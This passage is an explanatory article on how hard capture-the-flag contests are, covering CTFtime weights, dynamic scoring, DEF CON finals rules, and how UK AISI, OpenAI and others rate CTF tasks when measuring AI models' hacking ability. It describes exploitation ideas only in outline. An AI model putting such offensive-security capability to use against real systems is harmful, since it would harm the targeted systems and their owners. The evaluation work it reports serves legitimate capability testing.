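But the same voters also judge whether the contest was fair and well run. SekaiCTF ended on 79.25 out of 82.5 on CTFtime, and two of its lowest votes, 30 and 35, came from players angry that the organisers had included a challenge without proving it could be solved. One of them still called the challenges awesome. In May 2026, a player on CTFtime gave another event a 1 for four delays, weak infrastructure, reused challenges and the lack of a rule on AI. A third event got a 1 that month for leaking players' IP addresses.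 Another voter called it one of the best CTF competitions and gave it 12 out of 25.

Others vote strategically. In a 2025 CTFtime vote, apparently for ImaginaryCTF, a player who thought the weight should be between 55 and 65 voted 1 for "balance". This makes sense for someone who expects the others to vote 99. If 49 teams vote 99, a fiftieth vote of 60 lowers the average to 98.2, while a vote of 1 lowers it to 97.0. At the December 2024 event, one player gave the maximum partly to balance somebody else's 1, but with votes capped at 25, no single vote could cancel it.

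That contest ended with a weight of 80.08 out of a possible 99.03, almost the same as SekaiCTF's. Voters gave it 81% of its maximum and SekaiCTF 96%, so players rated the two events differently despite their similar weights.

### The weights of some well-known events

The table lists weights from CTFtime, several of them calculated by halving the winner's rating points.

| Event | Intended players | Weight |
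|---|---|---|
| DEF CON finals 2025 | Teams that have qualified | 100.00 |
| DEF CON finals 2022 | Teams that have qualified | 96.33 |
| ångstromCTF 2023 | Mainly high school students | 86.30 |
| UMDCTF 2026 | Open and academic divisions | 85.48 |
| DEF CON qualifier 2024 | Open to all | 77.38 |
| DEF CON qualifier 2023 | Open to all | 76.38 |
| DEF CON qualifier 2025 | Open to all | 69.44 |
| DawgCTF 2025 | Introductory | 69.00 |
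| GPN CTF 2026 | Beginners and experienced players | 69.00 |
| DEF CON qualifier 2026 | Open to all | 63.22 |
| DEF CON finals 2024 | Teams that have qualified | 35.00 |
| DEF CON finals 2023 | Teams that have qualified | 34.49 |
| Hack The Box contests, average of 24 | Varies | 26.26 |
| picoCTF, average of 6 | First-time players | 0.00 |

The DEF CON finals, an attack-defence contest among a small number of qualifying teams, are the strangest case, because their weight has changed far more than their difficulty probably has. The weight was 96.33 in 2022, when a public vote on CTFtime cut it to 34.49 for 2023. It was 35 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Voters could have raised it from 35 to 70 at most, so an administrator presumably intervened.

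As a result, ångstromCTF had two and a half times the weight of the DEF CON finals in 2023. ångstromCTF's organisers promised a very wide range of difficulty, and it attracted strong teams, including the winner, kalmarunionen, which came seventh in the DEF CON qualifier that year. But the top five teams tied on 3,230 points, presumably because they had solved everything. In 2025, the weight of the introductory DawgCTF was within half a point of the DEF CON qualifier's.

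The averages for picoCTF and Hack The Box come from CTFtime's *CTFs*, a list of contest series. A weight of zero means that an event doesn't count in the ranking, so the zero can't be placed on a scale of difficulty. picoCTF's zero therefore doesn't mean that its challenges are trivial. In 2024, the top teams on CTFtime's BSidesSF scoreboard all earned zero rating points, and two years later the same contest had a weight of 25.

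Hack The Box's average covers several kinds of contest, including Cyber Apocalypse, a large public one that CTFtime lists among the company's events. In mid-2025, players voting on a Hack The Box contest said it was harder than the year before, and one complained that the gaps between easy, medium and hard were inconsistent. The limit was still 25, and the contest's weight on CTFtime was 22.

Comparing finals with their own qualifiers avoids some of the problems of comparing unrelated contests. Organisers generally want a final to test the best teams from the qualifier, so if weight followed difficulty, the final should usually be heavier. CTFtime lists separate average weights for the qualifiers and finals of eight series. The final is heavier in three (VolgaCTF, Codegate and ASIS) and lighter in five (DEF CON, CSAW, DefCamp, Nuit du Hack and M*CTF). CSAW's organisers describe their final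 as "harder", but its average weight is 28.66, against 32.52 for the qualifier. Some finals may have lower weights because few teams can enter them, so fewer players have a reason to vote for them.

### Prestige and strong opponents

Weight is more useful as a rough guide to prestige. In 2018, Order of the Overflow, the group then running the DEF CON contest, gave places in the finals to the winners of HITCON CTF, C3CTF, PlaidCTF and 0CTF. These four events have average weights between 67.86 and 89.26, and only 15 of the roughly 130 series with the most events on CTFtime average 67.86 or more. The organisers' choices therefore agreed quite well with the weights, though the two aren't independent, because a guaranteed place in the finals would itself have attracted strong teams and high votes.

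Events with high weights also tend to have strong teams at the top. Maple Mallard Magistrates won Google's 2023 contest, and a team whose name is a splash emoji came third. About six weeks later, the two teams finished first and second in the DEF CON finals. This is only one example, but the pattern is probably common, because a team is unlikely to win the ranking if it skips many events with weights close to 100.

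You can infer much more from a high weight than from a low one. Unless an administrator chose the number, an event with a weight of 90 has almost certainly run several times and pleased many experienced players. An event with a weight of 25 may be poor, easy, new or excellent. The 2023 DEF CON finals had a low weight despite having one of the year's strongest fields of competitors.

The formula also doesn't account for the strength of the other teams. At two events with the same weight, a team that comes tenth with half the winner's score earns the same number of rating points, whether the nine teams above it are students or DEF CON champions. niklasb's *ctf glicko2* instead used the 2016 scoreboards to rate teams by whom they finished above and below.

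### Why 500 points at one event aren't 500 at another

CTFtime's formula divides each team's points by the winner's, so it never compares raw points from different events. Players often make that comparison when they see "500 points" on a solved challenge, and it is especially unreliable under dynamic scoring.

An organiser using dynamic scoring sets a maximum and a minimum for each challenge. As new solves bring the value down, teams that have already solved the challenge lose points too. BSidesSF's organisers warned players in 2026 that their scores might fall for this reason. The default curve in rCTF's *Scoring providers* closely follows this formula, where *s* is the number of solves and is at least 1:

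points = minimum + (maximum − minimum) ÷ (1 + ((*s* − 1) ÷ 11.92)^1.206)

A challenge with a maximum value of 500 and a minimum of 100 is worth 500 after one solve, 481 after two, 334 after ten and 162 after fifty. Its value falls to 300, halfway between the limits, after about thirteen solves.

The formula uses the number of solves but not the number of teams, so challenges with the same solve rate can have different point values. Suppose 10% of teams solve a challenge at each of two events. At an event with 100 teams, that is 10 solves, and the challenge is worth 334 points. At an event with 500 teams, it is 50 solves, and the challenge is worth 162. Challenges with the same point value can also have different solve rates. A challenge worth 334 points may have been solved by half the teams at an event with 20 teams or by 2% at an event with 500.

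Organisers can also choose a different curve. With the same maximum and minimum, rCTF's other gradual curves based on solves give values from 260 to 403 after ten solves. One unusual option keeps the challenge at 500 for the first two solves and drops it to zero at the third. Another uses the timing of the event. On the default scale, a challenge that one team solved and one that nobody solved, perhaps because it was broken, are both worth 500 points.

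Some organisers start harder challenges at higher values, so the final values reflect both the organisers' forecast of difficulty and the number of teams that solved each challenge. In one task list on CTFtime, the highest values are 1,000 points for hard challenges, 750 for medium ones and 465 for easy ones. The starting values were probably 1,000, 750 and 500. An easy challenge called "a-spell-as-old-as-time" finished on 465, so very few teams can have solved it. A medium web challenge called "i-got-the-keys" finished on 222, even though it had apparently started 250 points higher. Players found the web challenge easier than the other one, although the organisers had expected it to be harder.

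## How hard are elite finals such as DEF CON CTF, and compared with what?

The DEF CON final's event weight is a poor guide to its difficulty, and the organisers don't give difficulty labels to the services that teams attack. Understanding a result in the final requires knowing how teams qualify and how they take points from one another.

### Getting in

Most finalists come through an open qualifier. According to CTFtime, the 2026 qualifier ran online for 48 hours in May in the jeopardy format. The final followed in Las Vegas in August.

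One group writes both rounds for several years and then hands over to another. The current organisers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, are more than 30 students and alumni of the University of British Columbia and Carnegie Mellon. They won a four-year term through competitive bidding, according to UBC Computer Science's *UBC competitive hacking team to organize this year’s top-tier cybersecurity competition* (2026). They had won the previous four finals as Maple Mallard Magistrates.

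The 2026 final therefore had new authors, and its usual winners did not play. Georgia Tech reports that Blue Water won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797. One of Blue Water's players had come second three years in a row. The team Blue Water kept losing to was no longer playing, so the win doesn't show that the final had become easier or that Blue Water had improved.

The number of places in the final also changes. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2013), which then ran the contest, had 20 teams in its final. There were 24 in 2018 (Order of the Overflow, *DEF CON CTF 2018*, 2018), 16 in 2020 and 2021, and 12 in 2025.

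The selectivity of the DEF CON qualifier is uncertain because sources give very different team counts. The 12 finalists of 2025 came from more than 2,000 teams, according to UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025). But CTFtime ranked only 263 teams in the 2024 qualifier, and CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) gives 686 for the 2026 qualifier. The contest's popularity probably didn't change that much, so the figures may count different things, such as teams that registered and teams that scored. Twelve finalists would be 0.6% of 2,000 teams but 4.6% of 263.

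Some teams have also qualified by winning other contests, as they could in 2018. Order of the Overflow (2020) lists 16 finalists, six of whom had already qualified, one as the previous year's winners and five through other contests. In 2021, only four of the 16 had already qualified, partly because one team had done so through both PlaidCTF and HITCON. Whether a team just below the cutoff in the qualifier reached the final could therefore depend on who had won other contests months earlier.

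### How a final is scored

Order of the Overflow (2021) set out unusually complete rules for the 2021 final. The game runs in short rounds called ticks. In each round, the organisers put a new flag into every team's copy of each service, and teams can score in three ways.

A team gets 1 attack point for each flag it steals. Each round, it also gets 1 defence point for every service where another team's copy was broken into and its own wasn't. The rest of the points come from King of the Hill challenges, in which teams compete to produce the best solution to a problem instead of attacking one another. The best solution earns 10 points each round, and the next four earn 6, 3, 2 and 1.

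At the end, the organisers divide each team's total in a category by the highest total in that category. Attack and defence each count for 35% of the final score, and King of the Hill counts for 30%.

Suppose a final has four teams, one service and one King of the Hill challenge, and lasts one round. Team A has found a flaw in the service and uses it to steal flags from C and D. Team B has no working attack but has patched the flaw. Team C steals D's flag through what the rules call a stealth port, which hides the attack from the victim but halves the value of the flag.

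| Team | Attack points | Defence points | King of the Hill points | Final score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | 35 + 35 + 18 = 88 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 + 35 + 30 = 65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 8.75 + 0 + 6 = 14.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 |

If C and D patch the service before a second round, A's attack is as clever as before but steals nothing. B's patch also earns nothing, because a team earns a defence point only when another team is exploited. The attack and defence scores for that round are all zero, as they would be if no team had found the flaw.

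The rules give no points for keeping a service running. Many attack-defence contests do, to stop teams from protecting a service by switching it off. Order of the Overflow instead tested each patch and installed it only if the service still worked. Over the 2021 final, teams tried 510 patches and the organisers installed 274, according to Order of the Overflow's *DEFCON CTF finals 2021 (whole game)* (2021).

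The same page shows that the number of flags a team stole is, by itself, a poor measure of how well it did. StarBugs stole 2,707, the most of any team, but finished fourth with 539 points. Katzebin stole four fewer and won with 869. Every team lost some flags, but every team also stole at least 297, so these finalists avoided the days without a stolen flag that weaker teams can have in this format.

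Other finals have used different rules. In 2018, attack and defence each counted for 40% and King of the Hill for 20%. DEFKOR00T won with 940 points, although second-placed PPP beat them in both defence and King of the Hill. PPP also lost the 2020 final by just two points, 968 to 970, and the organisers, Order of the Overflow, acknowledged in their *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* that virtually all their own mistakes affect the outcome.

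Since 2022, the final has also included LiveCTF, a knockout tournament in which one player from each team races to solve a jeopardy challenge. Carnegie Mellon University reports that LiveCTF narrowed the winners' overall lead in 2025. The 2026 organisers added a rebate, which gave teams back part of the points they lost for a stolen flag if they could recover the flag from recordings of their network traffic.

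### One flaw, many prices

Every flag in the 2021 final earned one attack point, however hard the service was, but the number of flags a team could take before something stopped it varied.

In 2020, the organisers closed a service as soon as any team had stolen 600 flags from it. With 16 teams, an attacker that could break into every opponent would take 15 flags a round and reach the limit in 40 rounds. It would earn 600 attack points, or 300 if it always used the stealth port. If all the opponents patched the flaw after three rounds, the attacker would earn 45 points. A team that finished its attack just after a rival had reached the limit would earn no attack points from it.

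Before 2018, organisers often used zero-sum scoring, in which a stolen flag moved points from the victim to the attacker. Order of the Overflow objected that slower teams soon ran out of points, after which their flags were worthless. An attack's value therefore depended on whether its victims still had points to lose, and an easy attack launched early could earn more than a hard one launched late.

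The difficulty of *finding* a flaw also depends on the rules. Normally, a team that has been attacked can study the traffic to work out what the attacker did, then patch the hole and replay the attack against everyone else. A flaw that is hard to find but easy to exploit therefore becomes easy for everyone soon after the first attack. Order of the Overflow found that stealth ports prevented this in 2020, since each team had to find such flaws for itself by reverse-engineering the program. The same flaw in the same program could therefore be much harder for the second team to exploit in one final than in another.

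SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) is an account by a member of Friendly Maltese Citizens, which came eighth of 12 teams. One of the services, Jukebooox, was a virtual jukebox that players attacked by uploading malicious songs. The first stage required knowledge of audio modulation, which the team didn't have, so, like many other teams, it captured a working attack and replayed it.

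The second stage was harder to copy. It simulated a laptop recording the music onto a hard disk, and certain sounds made the disk fail. After at least 16 failed writes, the program would release a piece of memory but keep using it, which an attacker could exploit. Friendly Maltese Citizens spotted this error but couldn't trigger it until they used a sound file captured from another team. They then built the rest of the attack themselves. The writer learned only afterwards why the sound worked, and wondered whether any team had fully understood it.

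It isn't obvious how to count solves here, because the team stole flags in both stages but solved neither without help. The players gave a third stage little attention because they were busy elsewhere, so their failure to solve it is almost no evidence of its difficulty.

The time of the first flag theft from each service would be an imperfect measure of difficulty. It resembles the first solve time of a jeopardy challenge, and no team can have copied the first successful attack. But teams can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it, which would delay or prevent the first theft. Finalists in 2025 could also work on attacks overnight, when the game network was closed, so an attack finished at 2 a.m. would not steal a flag until 10 a.m. The measure would also cover only a dozen teams, all of them very good.

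Teams may never reach the hard parts of a service if an easy flaw causes it to close early. Some services in 2020 had several stages or many separate flaws. When one team exploited an early flaw often enough to reach 600 flags, the service closed, and the organisers regretted that this cut short the exploration of several services.

### The qualifier's solve counts

The qualifier avoids these problems because its challenges don't change when somebody solves them. Order of the Overflow's *Scoring Playground*, a tool for trying out different scoring formulas, lists solve counts for 24 challenges from the 2019 qualifier, excluding a separate group of "speedrun" challenges.

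| Challenge | Teams that solved it | Minutes to first solve |
|---|---|---|
| welcome_to_the_game | 1,252 | 0 |
| cant_even_unplug_it | 390 | 4 |
| know_your_mem | 122 | 39 |
| babyheap | 88 | 40 |
| mamatrace | 31 | 26 |
| LCARS000 | 24 | 193 |
| LCARS022 | 9 | 35 |
| papatrace | 2 | 751 |
| LCARS333 | 1 | 23 |

The median challenge had 32 solves, about 2.6% as many as the welcome challenge. At least 862 teams solved the welcome challenge but not the next easiest. Even the winning team, PPP, earned only 3,591 of the 4,331 points that the 24 challenges were worth at the end, or 83%. The tenth-place team earned 59%.

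The tool uses records of successful submissions, so it wouldn't list a challenge that nobody solved, and the real range may have been even wider. The data are seven years old, but there is no sign that the organisers have stopped including easy challenges. The Nautilus Institute, which ran the 2022 qualifier, says the first one released appeared on the scoreboard as "mic check 1".

Irregular found that solve rates and first solve times mostly agreed at DownUnderCTF, but they agree much less here. Only one team solved LCARS333, but it took 23 minutes, less time than any of the 88 teams that solved babyheap needed for that challenge. The names suggest that the three LCARS challenges formed a series. If so, LCARS333 might have been quick for a team that had worked out the first challenge and almost impossible for teams still stuck on it.

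Solve counts also depend on team size. In 2026, CloudLabs UFSCar's team, pwn de queijo, had about 73 participants. It solved 20 challenges and came 28th, which wouldn't have qualified it for the final even in 2018.

One of those 20 was rfc1149a, named after an April Fools' standard for sending internet traffic by pigeon. Players received photographs of paper strips covered in data, and a large group typed them out by hand. The strips contained parts of a conversation with a website, but the eight characters that would log a player in as the administrator were missing. A team member realised that the damaged message included a checksum, a number calculated from all its contents. Using it, the team could narrow about 4.3 billion candidates for the missing characters to 34,800, few enough to try. Another player first had to work out the exact second the server sent the message, since one wrong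 digit in the time would have changed the checksum.

Finding the checksum trick took insight, but getting through the typing was mostly a matter of having enough people. A talented player working alone might have thought of the trick without getting far enough to use it.

The team failed on another challenge, night-owl, for a different reason. It was a 20-second radio recording, supposedly from a system that students use to answer quizzes in class. The players correctly recovered 68 tones, then spent their time looking for student IDs and answers, which any real system would need but the recording didn't contain. The solution was to turn each tone into a character and keep only the lowercase letters and underscores. CloudLabs UFSCar called it a poor challenge because the signal contradicted the story. Even at this level, some of the difficulty can come from guessing what the author had in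 mind.

### What people mean by "DEF CON level"

DEF CON challenges vary widely in difficulty. In the 2019 qualifier, one challenge was solved by 1,252 teams and another by a single team, while the LiveCTF challenges from the final are meant to be solvable by a top player in roughly an hour. When Tang and colleagues judged that two or three of their campus challenges approached DEF CON standard, most readers would probably have taken that to mean "very hard", but the comparison doesn't specify which DEF CON challenges they had in mind. It would be more informative to say that a challenge seems about as hard as one that 30 teams solved in the 2019 qualifier.

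The phrase sometimes refers to the format instead. kawing-ho, a player writing about their first attack-defence contest, placed it between an ordinary jeopardy event and the "chaotic/hardcore" contests "at the DEFCON level". Here the phrase describes the experience of playing for several days while other teams attack you. You could have that experience with fairly easy services if the other teams were good.

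"Elite" makes most sense as a description of the field. Almost any team that reaches the final is strong, and a team that does well there has beaten other strong teams. The label is much less reliable as a description of an individual player. In *DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups*, Hume (2018) describes playing in the final for Samurai, the team that had won the qualifier. Hume was a programmer with a little reverse engineering experience and no skill in writing exploits, and contributed mainly to the King of the Hill challenges, which involved more ordinary programming. Hume could rightly put "DEF CON finalist" on a CV, but an employer who took it to mean expertise in attacking software would have been wrong.

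Changes in team size make this worse. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013) limited teams to eight people and banned swapping. By 2025, SRLabs described the organisation needed when 30 or more people play together, some remotely, so a 2025 finalist may have had far more teammates than a 2013 finalist.

Other elite contests choose their finalists differently. DiceCTF, which also has a very high event weight, planned a 12-team final for 2026 too. According to CTFtime, it reserved four places for teams made up entirely of players from the United States and Canada, and gave the other eight to the top teams in an open division. A North American team could therefore qualify ahead of a team from elsewhere that had beaten it. Both contests have 12 finalists, but the twelfth-best team in the qualifier might reach one final and not the other.

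## What do evaluators mean by apprentice, practitioner and expert?

When evaluators began testing whether AI systems could hack, they took challenges from capture-the-flag competitions and labelled them by each competition's intended audience. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since replaced those labels with four tiers named after levels of human expertise, from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

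### High school, university and professional

The institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its *Fourth progress report*, its first technical post described tests that it ran in April 2024. That post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), says the institute gave five language models 83 picoCTF challenges "aimed at high school students" and 12 CSAW challenges "aimed at university students". Experts also wrote ten private challenges, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. Each model had three attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

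The most capable models solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges. On the CSAW challenges, they sometimes reverse engineered files but made no progress in any other category.

UK AISI claimed more than its test could show when it wrote in its summary that the models struggled with "university-level problems". An audience label covers a wide range of difficulty, and there were only 12 CSAW challenges, each worth about 8 percentage points, so a different dozen might have given quite a different score. UK AISI also gave the models extra CTF software for the harder challenges, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that changed.

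OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), a safety report on the model, describes hacking tests that used 172 competition tasks, ranging "from high-school to collegiate to professional CTFs". OpenAI used the same three audience labels in the equivalent report on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering (OpenAI, December 2024).

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
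|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

All three models did best on the high school tasks, but their results don't clearly separate the collegiate tasks from the professional ones. GPT-4o solved none of the collegiate tasks and 1% of the professional ones, which must be one task or possibly two. OpenAI reported the same score for o1 on both groups, and only o1-preview did clearly better on the collegiate tasks. The two groups may have overlapped in difficulty, or most tasks in both may have been too hard for these models to show a difference.

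The number of attempts also affects these percentages. OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each task and o1 twelve, while UK AISI gave the models it tested three. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, 65% in ten and 72% in twelve.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a single overall success rate on CTF challenges for each OpenAI model: 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. This is a large improvement, but a reader can't tell from the overall rates whether the newer model had learned to solve the professional tasks or only the remaining easier ones.

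### Four tiers and their definitions

In November 2024, the British institute's American counterpart published the new tiers in a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI, 2024). The tiers belong to a scale from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6. The table combines that report's definitions with the fuller ones in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

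| Level | Tier | Experience | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, but some technical skill | Data analyst, software engineer |
| 2 | Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience | Less-skilled hacker for hire, opportunistic criminal |
| 3 | Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialism in one area | Ransomware developer, analyst who monitors networks for attacks |
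| 4 | Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of several areas | Veteran of the field |

Levels 5 and 6 stand for moderately and well-resourced nation states, so the scale measures one person's experience only up to level 4 and an organisation's resources above that. UK AISI had no tasks at levels 5 and 6 in 2024. In a second joint report that December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said automated tests for these levels are inherently difficult to build because nation-state attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced.

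The institute hasn't always described the tiers consistently. The summary of the *Trends Report* defines apprentice-level as less than one year of experience, but the glossary says one to three. "Less than one year" is probably a mistake, since both joint reports from 2024 and UK AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also use one to three years. Under the one-to-three-year definition, someone six months into a first security job doesn't quite fit any tier.

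The meaning of "expert" has also changed in retelling. The *Trends Report* says that an expert task requires more than ten years of experience, but the government's announcement of it, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says "up to 10 years of experience". The announcement's wording sets a maximum, so it would include a task that a second-year employee could do.

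### Who decides, and on what evidence

In both 2024 reports, the person who created a task, or adapted it from a public challenge, proposed its tier. One of UK AISI's cybersecurity researchers then adjusted the ratings to keep them consistent across the whole set.

Reviewers rate a task separately in each of nine areas that it tests, such as finding flaws, exploiting them, and working with networks. They don't give it an overall rating. In one task, the solver must break out of a chroot jail, a restricted part of a computer's file system. Reviewers rated it apprentice level for exploiting flaws and for mastery of operating systems, but non-expert level for networking. A task that UK AISI describes as practitioner-level for finding flaws may therefore have a higher rating in another area.

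This makes failures hard to interpret. US AISI and UK AISI point out that a model with good enough networking skills could still fail the chroot task because it can't exploit the flaw. The failure would still lower its networking score.

Of the 47 tasks in the November 2024 set, 15 came from CSAW, and reviewers had better evidence for these because they could look at how CSAW participants had done. The other 32 were private, so no contest had tested them on people. But even the CSAW results don't quite match the tasks the models attempted, because UK AISI cut down the instructions, while human players might have received more detail. A typical prompt gave the address where the flag was hidden and asked the model to find the flag. If players had more detail, their results would make a task look easier than the version in the test.

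UK AISI changed its challenges and how it rated them, rather than only renaming its old labels. By November, the set contained only CSAW and private tasks, so all 83 picoCTF challenges had gone. The 12 CSAW challenges from the spring may be among the later 15, though UK AISI doesn't say so. Reviewers rated every task on the new scale instead of giving all the university challenges one tier. Under the definitions in the *Trends Report*, a technical non-expert's knowledge is comparable to "high school to university level expertise", and an apprentice has at least university-level expertise in security, so a "university" challenge could belong to either tier.

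The set has become much harder since 2024. In November of that year, US AISI reported 29 non-expert tasks and 14 apprentice tasks, which leaves about four for the upper two tiers. By July 2026, the full set had 96 tasks. UK AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time: 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. The upper two tiers make up 39% of those 70 tasks, up from about 9% of the 2024 set, so overall success rates from 2024 and 2026 are hard to compare. Success rates within a tier are easier to compare if reviewers have applied the same standard throughout.

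Each tier has so few tasks that one or two can change a score substantially. In November 2024, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice tasks, or 5 of 14. A month later, the same model scored 46%, or 6 of 13, in the second joint report. That report also gives two scores for o1 on the 13 apprentice tasks, 46% in its summary and 36% in its results, but only 46% corresponds to a whole number of tasks.

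### Results by tier

According to the AI Security Institute, the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. The first success on an expert task also came in 2025, and a later post by the institute says no model could complete one before April of that year. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 73% mentioned earlier.

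These rates come from a stricter measure than the scores in the 2024 joint reports. For those reports, UK AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. For the later figures, it averaged over all attempts. A task solved once in ten attempts counts as 1 in the earlier scores and 0.1 in the later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36% in November 2024 therefore doesn't mean that it was already most of the way to the 50% of 2025.

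The newer models were also allowed to use more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). UK AISI let Mythos Preview and the models it was compared with use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the practitioner and expert tasks. The limit on the two lower tiers was 2.5 million. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a June 2026 study in which raising such limits changed how difficult a task the models could solve. Anyone quoting the 73% should therefore include the token limit.

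In July 2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well in all four tiers of the 70 tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. By then, the test was too easy for some of the newest closed models. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the set's six longest tasks, which take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more.

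### From a task to a person

These results don't establish that a model which solves most expert tasks is as good as a human expert, partly because nobody has shown that the tasks need an expert. UK AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its set and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Timing experts can confirm that they are able to do a task, and how quickly, but not that less experienced people would fail.

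The CSAW results can fill part of this gap. If many student teams solved a challenge, it can't require ten years of professional work. But if hardly any did, they might have struggled because the subject was obscure rather than because they lacked experience.

People with ten years of experience can also have very different skills. UK AISI's practitioner tier includes both criminals who write ransomware and analysts who watch company networks for intruders. An analyst might spend a decade learning to recognise suspicious traffic without ever writing an attack on a compiled program. A student who has spent two years almost entirely on such attacks could easily do better on a task that requires one.

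The definitions fit specialists especially poorly. A practitioner may be a technical expert in one area, while an expert needs deep knowledge of several. By this standard, a cryptographer who has spent 15 years only breaking ciphers is arguably a practitioner. Yet that cryptographer may find an "expert" cryptography task routine, while a veteran with broader experience may be unable to start it. Similarly, someone who works in a recording studio might have immediately recognised the audio modulation that delayed finalists at DEF CON in 2025.

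It would be fairer to read "expert-level" as meaning that reviewers expect a person to need an expert's skill in at least one area to solve the task, which is roughly the 2024 definition. The two institutes also warned that there was "no guarantee" that their tasks reflected realistic workflows for the people each tier is named after.

### One task and a whole attack

An expert's work also involves combining many tasks. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that even its expert-level CTF challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across several computers and networks. To test attacks of this kind, it built cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

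The version of Mythos Preview that succeeded at 73% of expert tasks finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. It never finished a second range, Cooling Tower. Within weeks, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

Some gap between scores on single tasks and scores on long chains is to be expected, even if every step is manageable. If a person or model had a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and a single failure ended the attack, the chance of finishing would be about 3%. Real attackers can usually try again, so this figure is too pessimistic, but the risk of failure still grows with the number of steps. Long attacks also require planning and keeping track of what has already been tried.

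GLM-5.2 matched different models on the two kinds of test. On single tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the range called The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and overall got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the single-task results because it has only a few ranges. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because the model can't sustain a long plan.

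There were already signs of the same problem in the December 2024 report. In its tests, o1 solved some apprentice-level tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but none at apprentice level or above in planning and carrying out attacks. Calling o1 "apprentice-level" would have been partly right about the first two skills and wrong about the others, though US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that the tests weren't designed to cover planning and execution thoroughly.

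Irregular also separates solving isolated tasks from sustaining a whole intrusion, which it says can take an expert weeks or months. In *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular uses skill levels to describe the attackers the model could help, rather than to rank the model itself. It concludes that the model's improvement matters most to novices and moderately skilled attackers, and that highly skilled experts get help with "precise, narrow subtasks".

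Completing a range still demands less than an expert's job. UK AISI's ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, whereas a professional hired to break into a company quietly would fail if they set one off.

### Why use tiers at all?

UK AISI prefers to measure difficulty by the time human experts take, which it considers more objective than "alternative metrics". In the *Trends Report*, it doesn't explain why it also uses tiers, but it says it wants to give governments, industry and the public an accessible account of what AI can do. A minister with no security training can understand that AI systems have gone from failing most apprentice tasks to solving some expert ones.

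The tiers also suit an organisation that worries about misuse. The scale includes opportunistic criminals and ransomware developers and continues up to nation states, so it links a task's difficulty to the sort of attacker who could already do it without AI. If a model can do practitioner-level tasks cheaply, people who could previously manage only apprentice-level ones may become more dangerous. A solve rate from a student contest provides little evidence about that risk.

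Another advantage is that reviewers can assign a tier to a task that no contest has used. UK AISI wants private tasks because models are less likely to have seen the answers, and because it can design them around particular kinds of misuse. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to avoid helping attackers. The institute can publish a tier for these tasks without revealing their contents, whereas getting solve rates from a public competition would expose them.

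Anyone who doubts that a picoCTF challenge is easy can try it, but outsiders can't check the labels on most of UK AISI's private tasks and have to trust the reviewers. The 2024 reports give one-line descriptions of six example tasks. In one, rated non-expert, the solver has to forge a security certificate so that a local server appears to be at a safe web address. A software engineer could judge from this whether the idea sounds familiar, but would need the task itself to find out whether a non-expert could solve it.

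## Who has tried to convert one set of labels into another?

The main attempts to put CTF labels on a common scale come from people who test AI systems. They borrow challenges from several contests, so they have to explain how the contests compare. Cybench sorts whole collections of challenges by audience. A later benchmark gives each challenge one to five stars and matches each star level to a kind of person. Both schemes cover 38 of the same challenges but conflict on many of them.

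### Sorting whole collections by audience

Zhang and colleagues place Cybench above two earlier collections in difficulty. They call the InterCode-CTF tasks, which all come from picoCTF, high school-level. They call the tasks in the NYU CTF dataset university-level. Those all come from CSAW, which students at New York University organise. They call their own 40 tasks in Cybench professional-level.

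For the two lower levels, they rely on the UK AI Security Institute, which they say rated picoCTF as high school-level and CSAW as university-level. But the institute had said only which students the challenges were "aimed at" and had not rated their difficulty.

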